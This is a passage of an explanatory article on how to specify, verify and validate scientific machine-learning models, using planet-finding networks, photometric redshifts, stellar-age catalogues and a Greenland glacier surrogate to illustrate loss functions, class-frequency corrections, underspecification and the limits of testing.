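# Specifying and verifying what a scientific machine-learning model is meant to do

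## What is meant by an ideal, a design and a revealed specification

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to examples rather than written by a programmer. Scientists use such models to measure galaxies, infer what the universe contains, forecast the weather and predict the structures of molecules. A specification states what a system should do. Engineers have long written specifications for aircraft and software and tested the finished product against them. This is harder with a trained model because nobody writes out the rule, and its makers express much of what they want only through the examples they choose and the way they score its answers.

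In the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019), the British defence scientist Rob Ashmore illustrates the difficulty with the aviation rule that thrust reversers should work only while an aircraft is on the ground. A designer might put a switch on each main wheel strut and take two positive signals to mean "on the ground". Because a switch can break, the designer might also accept one switch signal plus a spinning wheel, but on a wet runway the wheel can slide without turning. Each version of the device handles only the cases somebody thought of, although the requirement covers them all. Ashmore adds that the makers of a trained model have to ask how the training data represent each case and how their tests address it. The York safety researcher Rob Alexander remarked on an engineers' mailing list that such problems are not peculiar to machine learning, or even to software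 (Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*); machine learning only adds new ways of getting something other than what one wanted.

### A trained model, by way of planets

Between 2009 and 2013, NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars. A planet that crosses the face of its star dims it slightly once per orbit. Earth would dim the Sun by 84 parts per million, according to Liu (2026) in *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence*. Kepler's software flagged periodic dips, but two stars eclipsing each other, a star that varies by itself, or an instrument fault can also produce them. Shallue and Vanderburg (2017), in *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to separate the planets from the rest.

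Their network is a function whose input is the brightness record, cut into lengths of one orbit that are overlaid and averaged into 2,001 numbers for the whole orbit and 201 for a close-up of the dip. Its output is a single score between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the signal is a planet. The network computes this score through multiplications and additions. Their coefficients, called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them.

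For examples, Shallue and Vanderburg took 15,737 Kepler signals that already carried labels, mostly the work of human reviewers; 3,600 had the label "planet candidate". They trained on 80% of these, used 10% to choose settings such as the number of layers, and kept the last 10% for a final test. Training lowers a *loss function*, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Theirs was the standard one for yes-or-no questions:

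$$C(w) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the set of all parameters, $M$ is the number of examples, $y_i$ is the label (1 for planet, 0 for anything else) and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's score. A signal labelled "planet" adds about 0.11 to the sum if the network scores it 0.9, and 2.3 if the network scores it 0.1. The computer takes 64 examples at a time, works out which small change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. It goes through the training data 50 times.

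That formula contains only labels and scores, not the planets themselves. The labels are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

### Three specifications

In September 2018 the safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started a blog, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The first post, *Building safe artificial intelligence* by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. It distinguished three kinds of specification, the ideal ("wishes"), the design ("blueprint") and the revealed ("behaviour"). *Goal Misgeneralization*, by other DeepMind researchers (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), later used the same nicknames.

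The *ideal specification* is what the designers would have the model do if they could get exactly what they wanted. The *design specification* is what they build towards. The *revealed specification* is what the trained model does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, illustrates the three with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug in reasonable time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is switched on.

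Definitions of the design specification differ in how much they include. Shah and colleagues equate it with the function that scores the model. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), also from DeepMind, includes more of the development process, such as the training algorithm and the environment in which a system learns. The broader definition suits science better, because a scientist's choice of examples often matters more than the choice of loss. Under this definition, the design specification consists of the training data, the loss function, the structure of the model, the metrics, and any *acceptance criteria*, which are thresholds set before testing that a model must meet before anyone uses it.

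For the planet network, the ideal is a high score when a planet orbiting the target star causes the dips, and a low score otherwise. This should hold for faint signals too, because Kepler was meant to find out how common Earth-sized planets are. The design is for the network to match the catalogue's labels using only the shape of the folded brightness record. The revealed specification shows in the final test, where the network agreed with 96% of the labels and ranked a randomly chosen planet above a randomly chosen false alarm 98.8% of the time.

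### Two ways to fall short

A trained model can miss the ideal because its design misses the ideal, or because training misses the design.

The design of Shallue and Vanderburg's network clearly misses the ideal in some cases. They checked a small part of the catalogue and found pairs of eclipsing stars wrongly labelled "planet candidate". A network that reproduced every label would reproduce those errors. A larger failure occurred on simulated signals from the Kepler team. The network classed as planets 17,044 of the 18,897 signals (90%) that imitated dips from a star next to the target. More training on the same inputs could not have fixed this, because the brightness record does not include where in the image the dimming occurred, and a neighbour's eclipse can produce the same numbers as a planet. The Autovetter, an older classifier whose inputs do include shifts in position, correctly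 rejected many of the real off-target signals that the network classed as planets.

Shah and colleagues show how training can miss a design. Two settings of a model's parameters may do equally well on the training data but give different results on other data. Which one training produces depends on the model's tendencies and on chance, such as the random starting values. In one of their experiments, a program moved about a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one for each collision with a monster. Shields protected it but earned no points. A program trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, although the scoring was correct throughout. Training on 100-step episodes removed the fault. Shallue and Vanderburg guarded against a milder form of this problem by training ten copies of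 their network from different random starts and averaging the scores, since copies can do better or worse on different kinds of input.

In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The planet network also passed 65% of simulated eclipsing stars, although it can detect even a subtle second eclipse in some records. Shallue and Vanderburg suggest that some of the simulated pairs did not resemble the training examples, or that the second eclipse was too faint to show in the inputs. On the wide reading, both are design faults. The 25-step episodes are too, although Shah and colleagues count them as a correct design with a bad outcome. The disagreement is largely about how to classify failures, but it matters in practice because anyone who treats the loss function as the whole specification will tend to overlook the data.

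In later planet finders, the design moves closer to the ideal. *ExoMiner++* (2025), a network for Kepler's successor TESS, takes images showing where the light dropped as input, and uses Kepler's cleaner labels to compensate for TESS's noisier ones. In *ExoMiner++ 2.0*, Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues (2026) added a map of the positions and brightnesses of neighbouring stars, without which the network could not recognise a crowded field. They report that the map improves detection of off-target signals. The design still differs from the ideal because the map deliberately leaves out stars beyond an 11-by-11-pixel patch, on the ground that they are unlikely to be the source of a signal.

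### Verification and validation

People who simulate physical systems had terms for this long before 2018. In computational science, *verification* means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* means checking that they are the right equations for the purpose. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to trained models, using a Greenland glacier as an example. Modellers often replace the full equations of ice flow with an approximation that needs less computation, and may then train a network to imitate the approximate simulation. A fast trained model that stands in for a slow simulation is called a *surrogate*, or emulator. Close agreement with the simulation is evidence that the network imitates it well, but checking whether the glacier behaves like the simulation requires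 measurements of the glacier.

Verification and validation map onto the three specifications fairly well. Verification compares the trained model with its design specification to find where training missed the design. Validation uses independent evidence about the real system to measure how close the model comes to the ideal. If a model passes verification but fails validation, the design is the first thing to check. The planet network's 96% belongs to verification, because the test labels come from the same catalogue as the training labels. The simulated signals come closer to validation because they do not depend on the catalogue's labels. They are still imperfect evidence, since Shallue and Vanderburg caution that some may be physically unrealistic.

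A model is always validated for a particular purpose. Shallue and Vanderburg concluded that their network was not ready to count planets without human review, and used it to rank candidates for people to examine. In a new search of 670 stars, they found 513 signals. They further tested the four that the network scored above 0.9, and two of these were accepted as planets.

"Validation" and "misspecification" each have more than one meaning. Machine-learning researchers call the examples they use for choosing settings a "validation set", which is unrelated to validation in the sense above. Astronomers call a planet "statistically validated" when other explanations of its signal have become improbable enough. *Alignment of Language Agents* uses "misspecification" for the gap between ideal and design, while statisticians use it for a mismatch between the assumed model or simulation and the process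 that produced the real data.

### Probabilities and unfamiliar data

Many scientific models return a *posterior*, the probability distribution of an unknown quantity given the data and the assumptions made beforehand. The statistical validation of planets works this way. Liu sets out the calculation: list the possible explanations of a signal, $H_1$ to $H_n$, give each a prior plausibility $p_i$, work out how probable the data $D$ would be under each, written $L_i$, multiply the two, and divide each product by the sum of all the products:

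$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{p_i L_i}{p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + \dots + p_n L_n}$$

The probabilities add up to one whether or not the list is complete, so a very low probability of a false alarm does not rule out instrument faults if nobody listed them. Liu also warns against treating a classifier's score as this probability.

A score can still be informative if it has good *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the signals a model scores near 0.9, about nine in ten should be planets. Among test signals that Shallue and Vanderburg's network scored above 0.9, 96% had the planet label. That is encouraging but coarse, and it applies to a collection in which nearly a quarter of the signals were planet candidates. In a search that turns up mostly noise, more of the high scores would be wrong. (Jakeman and colleagues use "calibration" in yet another sense,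 for adjusting a model's inputs, such as the friction under a glacier, until its outputs match observations.)

A change in the mix of signals is one kind of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Rapid Classification of TESS Planet Candidates with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Osborn, Ansdell and colleagues, 2019) reports a severe case. The team had to train their network on simulations because TESS had returned no data when they began. The network identified planets with 92% accuracy on simulated signals, but it classified as planets only 61% of the real signals that matched published candidates. Not every published candidate is a planet, so the true loss of performance may be smaller than these figures suggest, but Osborn and colleagues had warned that the network would do worse on real data.

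For this reason, a claim about a model should state the model's *operating range*, the set of inputs on which tests have shown that it meets its specification. Shallue and Vanderburg's network usually gave high scores to simulated planets whose signals were much stronger than the noise, but its scores fell steeply for weaker signals. Only 8% of the planets in its training set had signals that weak. Earth-sized planets in temperate orbits around Sun-like stars, which Kepler was built to count, probably do too.

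### A proposal for astronomy papers

In 2023, a physics student tried to apply the three specifications to astronomy in *Applying AI Safety Concepts to Astronomy*, an essay written for an introductory AI safety course and posted on LessWrong. The student had found it hard to tell from astronomy papers how the researchers had dealt with the risks of using AI, and proposed that papers state the ideal and design specifications at the beginning and evaluate the revealed specification at the end. The essay's example is CAMELS, a suite of simulated universes for training networks. Its ideal specification is to provide theoretical predictions for given observables, and its design specification is a network that approximates a function of the input parameters.

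The essay has limited authority. Its author professes "minimal experience in academia or AI research", asks readers whether the reasoning makes sense, and admits that evaluating the revealed specification is much more complicated than it sounds, but does not explain how to do it. The essay does not test its proposal on CAMELS or anything else. Some of its advice does not fit the subject. For example, it suggests asking the AI for its goal, which is no use with a network that can only return a score.

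The complaint behind it is still reasonable. Shallue and Vanderburg are candid about their network's limits, but a reader has to find the wrong labels in the description of the training set and the missing positions in the discussion of the simulations. Specialists have given similar advice independently of the student, and the first of the sixteen recommendations by Jakeman and colleagues is to state what a model is for.

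## Theory: what a loss function and a training set ask a model to do

A scientist who has written down what a model is for still has to turn that purpose into a loss function and a set of training examples. Each common loss function has a definite best answer, which may not be the one the scientist wanted. The scientist can work out that answer before training starts.

### The answer that minimises the loss

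The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth. A galaxy's *redshift* is the fraction by which the wavelengths have grown, and astronomers use it as a measure of distance. An exact redshift requires a spectrum, which takes a lot of telescope time, so large surveys estimate it from the galaxy's colours, meaning its brightness through a few filters. Colours can be ambiguous. Suppose a galaxy's colours imply that its redshift is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 2.5 with probability 0.4.

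Let $x$ stand for the colours, $y$ for the true redshift and $a$ for the model's output. Given unlimited examples and a flexible enough model, perfect training would find, for each $x$, the output with the lowest average loss over all the galaxies that share those colours. If the loss is the squared error, that average splits into two parts:

$$E[(y-a)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + \left(a - E[y \mid x]\right)^2$$

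Here $E[y \mid x]$ is the mean redshift of galaxies with colours $x$, and $\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)$ is their variance around it. The model's output affects only the last term, which is zero when $a$ equals the mean. In the example, the output with the lowest average squared error is therefore $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.18$. Almost no galaxy with these colours has a redshift near 1.18, but the average squared error there is 1.16, compared with 1.94 for an output of 0.3, which would be right for 60% of these galaxies. A network that outputs 1.18 meets its design specification perfectly but not the ideal one. More data or a larger network would only bring the output closer to 1.18. The same averaging blurs some weather forecasts.

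The median minimizes the expected absolute error, $|y-a|$. Raising $a$ by a small step adds that step to the loss for every galaxy with a redshift below $a$ and subtracts it for every galaxy above, so the loss stops falling when half the probability lies on each side. In the example the median is 0.3, a redshift the galaxy could have. But the output doesn't show that 2.5 is also possible, and a small change in the probabilities can change it greatly. If the probability of 0.3 fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the median would jump to 2.5.

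The logarithmic score works differently because the model outputs a probability $q_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and the loss is $-\log q_k$ for the answer that turns out to be true. If the true probabilities are $p_k$, the average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$. (Since $\log t \le t-1$, the sum of $p_k \log(q_k/p_k)$ is at most the sum of $q_k - p_k$, which is zero.) The best output is therefore the full conditional distribution, with 0.6 on one redshift and 0.4 on the other. Shallue and Vanderburg used the two-class version of this loss for their planet network. The score that minimizes it for a given signal is the share of training signals with the same brightness record that are labeled "planet", correctly or not.

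The structure of the model also matters. Many networks represent uncertainty with a single bell curve, and the bell curve with the best logarithmic score has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. For this galaxy, it would be centred on 1.18 with a standard deviation of 1.08, so its peak would fall where there are almost no galaxies. A network that can output two bell curves avoids this problem.

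Which of these losses is appropriate depends on what the prediction is for. Predicting 1.18 for every galaxy is fine for someone who wants the average redshift of a thousand such galaxies, but not for someone who wants to place one of them on a map.

### How class frequencies enter the answer

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are frequencies among the training galaxies, so what the model learns depends on which galaxies are chosen. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models in physics go wrong, points out that astronomers calibrate colour-based distances on smaller samples with precise distances. If those samples contain too many bright, nearby galaxies, they can introduce an unnoticed bias. In the example, extra nearby galaxies would raise the 0.6.

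When the answer is one of a few classes, a simple formula can correct for the wrong mix. Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ in the training set, $\pi'_k$ its frequency in the data to which scientists apply the model, and $p(k \mid x)$ the model's output. By Bayes' rule, $p(k \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_k$ times the probability of seeing $x$ in class $k$. Dividing by the old frequency, multiplying by the new one and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives

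$$p'(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

Developers often train on equal numbers of real and false events, because a classifier that sees 99 false events for every real one can score 99% by rejecting everything. Suppose such a classifier outputs 0.9 for an event, and only 1% of the events in the sky survey are real. The equal training frequencies cancel, which leaves

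$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

The event is probably false. A score of 0.9 from balanced training means real events look like this nine times as often as false ones do. Among 10,000 events, 100 are real and 9,900 are false. If 9% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones look like this, that makes 9 real events and 99 false ones. The classifier would have to output about 0.999 for the corrected probability to be 0.9.

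Raw scores are still useful for ranking. *GOATS* (2026) describes software for following up alerts from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which are automatic notices that something in the sky has changed. In a trial, the team kept only alerts that scored above 0.9 for being real rather than an artefact and met other conditions. With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the scores, so such a threshold can pick out the most promising alerts whatever the training mix. But the team would need to know that mix to read the threshold as "nine in ten are real". For Shallue and Vanderburg's network, whose training set was 23% planet candidates, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 0.23 in a search where 1% of signals were planets.

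The correction assumes that each class looks the same in training as in use and only the proportions differ. A classifier trained on bright supernovae and applied to faint ones violates this assumption, and reweighting the classes cannot fix the resulting errors. The original scores must also be accurate for the training mix, which scientists can check with calibration tests. Finally, scientists must know how common real events are where the classifier is used. If 2% of events were real instead of 1%, the corrected probability in the example would be 0.16 instead of 0.08.

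A single new class frequency may not be enough if the mix of objects changes with brightness. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) used early Rubin alerts to recheck catalogues of RR Lyrae stars, old pulsating stars that serve as distance markers. Of 40 candidates with at least 50 detections, eight turned out to be something else. The study predicts similar contamination in future catalogues, especially among faint objects, because fainter samples contain fewer RR Lyrae stars from the outer Galaxy and more active galaxies, whose central black holes are swallowing gas. A correction based on the average mix would then be wrong for both the brightest and the faintest objects, so each level of brightness needs its own correction.

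### Different functions with the same test score

Even a perfect loss and the right class frequencies constrain a model only on the kinds of input in its training data. If every distant galaxy in a training set also looks small, one network might learn to identify distant galaxies by colour and another by size. Both would pass a test on galaxies from the same set, but they would give different answers for a nearby galaxy that looks small.

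In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem *underspecification*. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, define it as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. To measure it, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. Fifty image classifiers performed almost equally well on the standard test. When the researchers blurred the test images or corrupted them in other ways, the differences between the classifiers were orders of magnitude larger on some tests.

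In medical models, the seed also affected how well a model for detecting eye disease worked on photographs from a new type of camera, and how well a skin-disease model worked on different skin types, although overall performance hardly changed. In models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, the seed influenced how much they relied on signs of hospital operations rather than the patient's physiology. Because only the seed differed, the design specification did not determine these properties. The experiments do not show how often this happens in astronomy.

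Later theory suggests why underspecified models often work anyway. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a July 2026 review of machine learning in fundamental physics, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich describe evidence that many kinds of neural networks have a strong bias toward simple functions. Natural data also tend to have simple structure, so the function that training selects is often a good one. But this bias doesn't guarantee a good function, because a shortcut such as "small means distant" can be simpler than the physical relationship.

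The experiments also suggest an easy check: train several copies and compare them on unusual inputs. Disagreement means the design doesn't fully determine what the model learns, but copies that agree may still all have learned the same shortcut. Averaging the copies' scores, as Shallue and Vanderburg did, hides disagreement unless the paper also reports the spread.

Physics has a related problem that no choice of test inputs can solve. Grosso and colleagues note that some combinations of cosmological parameters produce nearly identical observations. We can distinguish two networks that have learned different functions by finding an input on which they disagree, but distinguishing two universes that look the same in one kind of data requires a different kind of measurement.

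### Surrogates and confirmation bias

Scientists have never judged models by predictive accuracy alone. The astrophysicist David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar remark that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted new observations as accurately as Kepler's ellipses did. Astronomers preferred Kepler's model because it fitted with other ideas of the time, such as the Sun-centred system. In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024), Hogg and Villar argue that machine learning has a looser standard, under which a model is good if it predicts data held back from training. They identify two biases that arise when scientists use this standard where it is inappropriate.

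Hogg and Villar imagine two cosmology experiments that both need so many simulations that only a surrogate can supply them. Experiment A finds what everyone expected. Experiment B finds something very surprising about neutrino masses, which might be real or might come from a slight error in the surrogate. Rerunning either analysis with the original simulation would take an enormous amount of computation, and there is much more reason to do it for B. Researchers are therefore more likely to catch surrogate errors that produce surprises than errors that produce expected results, so the published record ends up closer to expectation than the evidence warrants.

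Testing the surrogate more thoroughly helps but does not remove the problem, because the range of possible starting conditions in cosmology is too large for any finite set of tests to cover. Simulations always took too much computing to repeat in full, so one could object that the bias existed before surrogates. Hogg and Villar reply that a successful surrogate greatly reduces the computing needed for the original analysis, so checking the analysis takes much more computing relative to doing it. They add that checking also becomes more important because a surrogate does not do exactly what the simulation does, as its vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs shows.

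They see no remedy except redoing every analysis with the full simulation, which would make the surrogate useless. But a team can partly fix the problem by choosing at random, before anyone has seen the results, which calculations to rerun. Whether a result gets checked then no longer depends on how surprising it is, though most results would still go unchecked.

### Regression outputs used in bulk

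Hogg and Villar's other bias affects catalogues. Astronomers may have careful measurements for a few thousand stars, train a network on them, and use it to label millions more. Suppose that the network's estimates of some property are on average 0.05 too high, with a random scatter of 0.1 from star to star. For one star, the bias is half the size of the scatter and hardly matters. In a mean over $N$ stars, the random errors partly cancel and the bias does not, so the bias measured in units of the statistical error is

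$$\frac{0.05}{0.1/\sqrt{N}} = 0.5\sqrt{N}$$

With 100 stars this comes to 5, and with 10,000 it comes to 50. Physicists conventionally require an effect of five standard errors, or "five sigma", before they claim a discovery, so with 100 stars a bias that was harmless for each star is already large enough to be mistaken for a discovery.

Such biases can follow directly from the squared-error loss. Suppose that the ages of stars follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that a star's spectrum amounts to a reading $z$ of its age with random error of variance $s^2$. The conditional mean, which minimises the squared error, is then

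$$\hat{y} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(z-\mu)$$

The fraction is less than one, so every estimate moves from the reading towards the mean age, $\mu$. If the two variances are equal, it moves halfway. Suppose a group of stars, perhaps those near the centre of the Galaxy, is on average 2 billion years older than $\mu$, and the network has no information about where they are. Their readings will average 2 billion years above $\mu$, but with equal variances their estimates will average only 1 billion years above it. The errors cancel over all stars, but the group's estimates remain 1 billion years too low on average, however many stars it contains.

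Hogg and Villar demonstrate the effect with artificial stars whose age falls with distance from the centre of the Galaxy. Each has an imitation spectrum of 110 numbers. They trained a small network on 4,096 stars, checked it on 2,048 others, and applied it to 100,000 more. In the check, the estimates were noisy but not strongly biased. But when they averaged the estimates for the 100,000 stars by distance, the result at the edges of the range was wrong by about 30 sigma. Simple averages of the 4,096 training ages were less precise but agreed with the truth. They conclude that the investigator in this example should "just use the training set".

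All the stars came from the same random process, so distribution shift did not cause the bias. The bias shrinks when the spectra contain more information about age, but Hogg and Villar deliberately made theirs uninformative. They say such spectra are common in the study of stars, where the effects of age are subtle.

In probabilistic terms, a regression output combines the evidence about one star with a prior that comes from the training set. Averaging a million outputs counts that prior a million times. Scientists should combine the *likelihoods*, the probability of each star's data under each possible age, and apply the prior once. The class-frequency correction similarly divides out the training frequencies. This is easy with two classes but harder in regression, where the prior is a whole distribution. Hogg and Villar also note that most regression models cannot produce likelihoods. They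 point to generative models, which predict the data from the label, as a promising alternative.

One could measure the bias and subtract it, but Hogg and Villar say that there are usually too few labelled objects to do this accurately. With $m$ labelled stars outside the training set, the bias in the example is known to within $0.1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.005 for 400 stars. The statistical error of a 100,000-star catalogue is 0.0003, so most of the apparent precision is lost. Still, their statement that these biases "do not have fixes" is too strong. If the true values vary by 0.3 from star to star, the 400 labelled stars alone would give the mean to within 0.015, three times the error of the corrected catalogue. The correction works only if the labelled stars are a random sample of the catalogue, but Hogg and Villar observe that labelled objects are usually the best data, or the earliest,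 or the easiest to obtain.

### Where machine learning is safe

Hogg and Villar do not want scientists to give up machine learning. They consider it safe in those parts of a project that have to work but that nobody needs to understand, and they compare it to the infrared detectors that astronomers rely on without knowing the solid-state physics in detail. Their examples include:

- **Fast decisions.** Particle detectors have to choose which collisions to record in a tiny fraction of a second, and Rubin's alerts need sorting every night. The team must preserve each version of the classifier exactly, so that later analysts can run it on simulated data and measure what it tends to miss.
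- **Searches for candidates and oddities.** A network may suggest a new material or pick out a strange object by any method at all, provided that people then test the suggestion by methods they understand.
- **Unwanted signals.** Maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, also contain emission from the Milky Way. Cosmologists need to remove it but need not explain it. The same goes for the quirks of an instrument.

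Hogg and Villar argue that a more flexible model is the more cautious choice for unwanted signals. If a very flexible model of the background cannot account for an effect, the effect is more likely to be real. This guards against false discoveries, but a model that can fit almost anything may also fit a real effect as background.

Grosso and colleagues similarly accept a tool that discards useful information, as long as it does so equally in the real data and in the reference samples. They also accept a biased tool if scientists can calibrate the bias away and quantify what remains. They rule out systematic errors that the standard checks don't detect.

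### An older problem

One can object that Hogg and Villar blame machine learning for troubles that physics always had. *Unknown Unknowns*, by Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, is about misspecification in general, but it can be used to support this objection. It counts a model as misspecified if it gets the causes wrong, even when it fits the data. By that definition, physicists have always worked with misspecified models and have made discoveries by finding out where they fail. For example, in 1998 two teams set out to measure how fast the universe's expansion was slowing and found that it was speeding up.

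The uneven scrutiny that Hogg and Villar worry about also occurs in older cases that involved no neural network. In 2011, the OPERA experiment appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. The surprise prompted additional checks, which traced the result to faulty equipment in the timing system. A similar fault that shifted a measurement towards the expected value might never have prompted such checks.

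The reply works better against the argument about surrogates than against the one about catalogues. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues accept that machine learning can make misspecification worse, because networks learn correlations without the causes behind them, and those correlations may fail on unfamiliar data. More importantly, the bias in Hogg and Villar's artificial catalogue came from averaging outputs that were only suitable for use one at a time, not from misspecification. The network was flexible enough, the training data were representative, and the loss function worked as usual. Hogg and Villar acknowledge that the mistake is older than neural networks, calling it "a straightforward point of statistics", but large machine-made catalogues make it much easier to commit.

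### What a finite number of tests can establish

Suppose that a model fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of inputs, and that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

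A hundred tests with no failures therefore bound the failure rate at about 3%, and 10,000 bound it at 0.03%. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The rule is most useful for rare, serious faults. For a classifier that gets 4% of cases wrong, counting the errors is enough.

How much protection this gives depends on how often scientists use the model. Rubin finds changes in the sky by subtracting an older image, called a template, from each new one. Rubin Observatory (2026) issued its first 800,000 alerts in February 2026 and expected the number to grow to seven million a night. The ten-year survey officially began at the end of June (US Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026). Nightly numbers vary a great deal with the weather and with how much of the sky has templates. In a cloudy and windy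 week in July, the observatory sent out about 1.4 million detections, an average of 200,000 a night (Rubin Observatory, *LSST Update 2026-07-17*, 2026). The latest count is 23,301 good detections from 17 processed exposures (Rubin Observatory, *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)*, 2026). Nearly all came from 26 November, a very unusual night because the telescope started late after eleven nights out of action.

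| Detections in one night | Failures per night still possible after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring this down to one |
|---|---|---|
| 23,301 (late November 2026) | 7 | 70,000 |
| 200,000 (average in mid-July 2026) | 60 | 600,000 |
| 7 million (expected eventually) | 2,100 | 21 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because detections from the same image are not independent. If a badly focused exposure can spoil every detection in it, 23,301 correct classifications from 17 exposures count as only 17 tests for that kind of fault, and the bound is 16%. The failure rate for a rare class can also be higher than the bound on the overall rate. If 1% of 10,000 test events are real, the test contains 100 real events, and the model could still miss 3% of real events.

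The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a failure, which is hard when the right answer is unknown. Grosso and colleagues call this the missing ground-truth problem. Physicists know the right answer in a simulation, but the simulation may not resemble the real data. They can also test on real data from a region where they expect no new effects, but that test relies on their expectation being correct. They often derive calibration corrections from fewer quantities than the model uses, so the corrections may miss errors in the rest. The difficulty is greatest for discoveries, because nobody can fully test a model on phenomena not yet observed.

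Finally, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Grosso and colleagues think that formal guarantees against every possible distribution shift may be unattainable. Training a model to give the same answer under two rival simulations makes it less sensitive to the choice between them, but nature may resemble neither. Many statistical checks also depend on the assumed model of the data being correct. Physicists can vary the assumptions they suspect and see whether the result holds, but this doesn't test the ones that nobody thought to question. The review therefore recommends several complementary checks, independent scrutiny of important results, and particular suspicion when scientists apply a model to data that differ strongly from its training and test data.

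## Written specifications in project documents and guidelines

Researchers have to define failure before they can count a model's failures. This is simple for the planet network, because a signal either comes from a planet or it doesn't. For a sea-level forecast, or a redshift that is off by 0.01, they have to choose how much error to allow, and staying within a limit chosen after seeing the results proves little. Several groups of scientists have published guidelines on what to decide beforehand, and a few large projects have written down specific numbers.

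### Sixteen recommendations and a glacier

Jakeman and colleagues make sixteen recommendations for researchers who use trained models to simulate physical systems. Four concern defining the problem, two concern verification and three concern validation. The other seven mostly involve documenting the data, settings and software as the work goes on. The four on defining the problem have to come before training. Researchers should write down the model's purpose, the conditions under which they will test and use it, the outputs that matter, and their reasons for choosing its structure over the alternatives.

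The other choices depend on the purpose. In the example of Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, a model meant to explain how the glacier behaves has to simulate its thickness and velocity everywhere. A model for assessing risk only has to get right the few numbers that matter for the decision, such as the loss of ice under different emissions scenarios. Jakeman and colleagues call the outputs that users need the *quantities of interest*. A simple surrogate may be enough to predict one or two of them, while a study of how icebergs break off needs complete maps. The purpose should also affect the loss function. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so Jakeman and colleagues suggest an asymmetric loss for a model that has to capture large events.

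They then distinguish four *domains*, the sets of conditions under which the model runs. In the verification domain, the model predicts the whole state of an ice sheet in simplified problems. In the calibration domain, modellers adjust the unknown friction under Humboldt Glacier until the model reproduces the measured speed of its surface. In the validation domain, the adjusted model predicts how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved over the past decade, and the modellers compare this with measurements they have not yet used. In the application domain, the model forecasts the change in the glacier's mass by 2100. The processes become more complex and the supporting data scarcer with each domain. Listing the domains together shows how far the model must extrapolate, from a decade of observations to a forecast for most of a century, under conditions that may differ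 from any in the training data.

Jakeman and colleagues accept that any threshold for "good enough" is subjective, and they want the people who will rely on the model to help set it. For example, they suggest a forecast of sea-level change from melting ice sheets by 2100 might need a precision of 1% of the mean value, or 2 millimetres for a predicted rise of 200 millimetres.

This criterion could favor a model whose uncertainty is underestimated. Nobody can compare the forecast with the sea level of 2100, so its precision has to be judged from the model's own uncertainty estimate. Leaving out a source of error makes that estimate smaller and the criterion easier to meet. Jakeman and colleagues reduce this danger by telling researchers to quantify every source of error, including unknown inputs, finite training data, imperfect training and the difference between the model's structure and reality.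 They admit that the last of these is hard to estimate, especially for models that contain no physical equations, and the 1% criterion can be no more reliable than that estimate.

### A completed checklist

*Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (Morrow, Crockett and colleagues, 2026) goes through all sixteen recommendations in an appendix. Jakeman is one of the paper's four authors, so it should be a favourable case.

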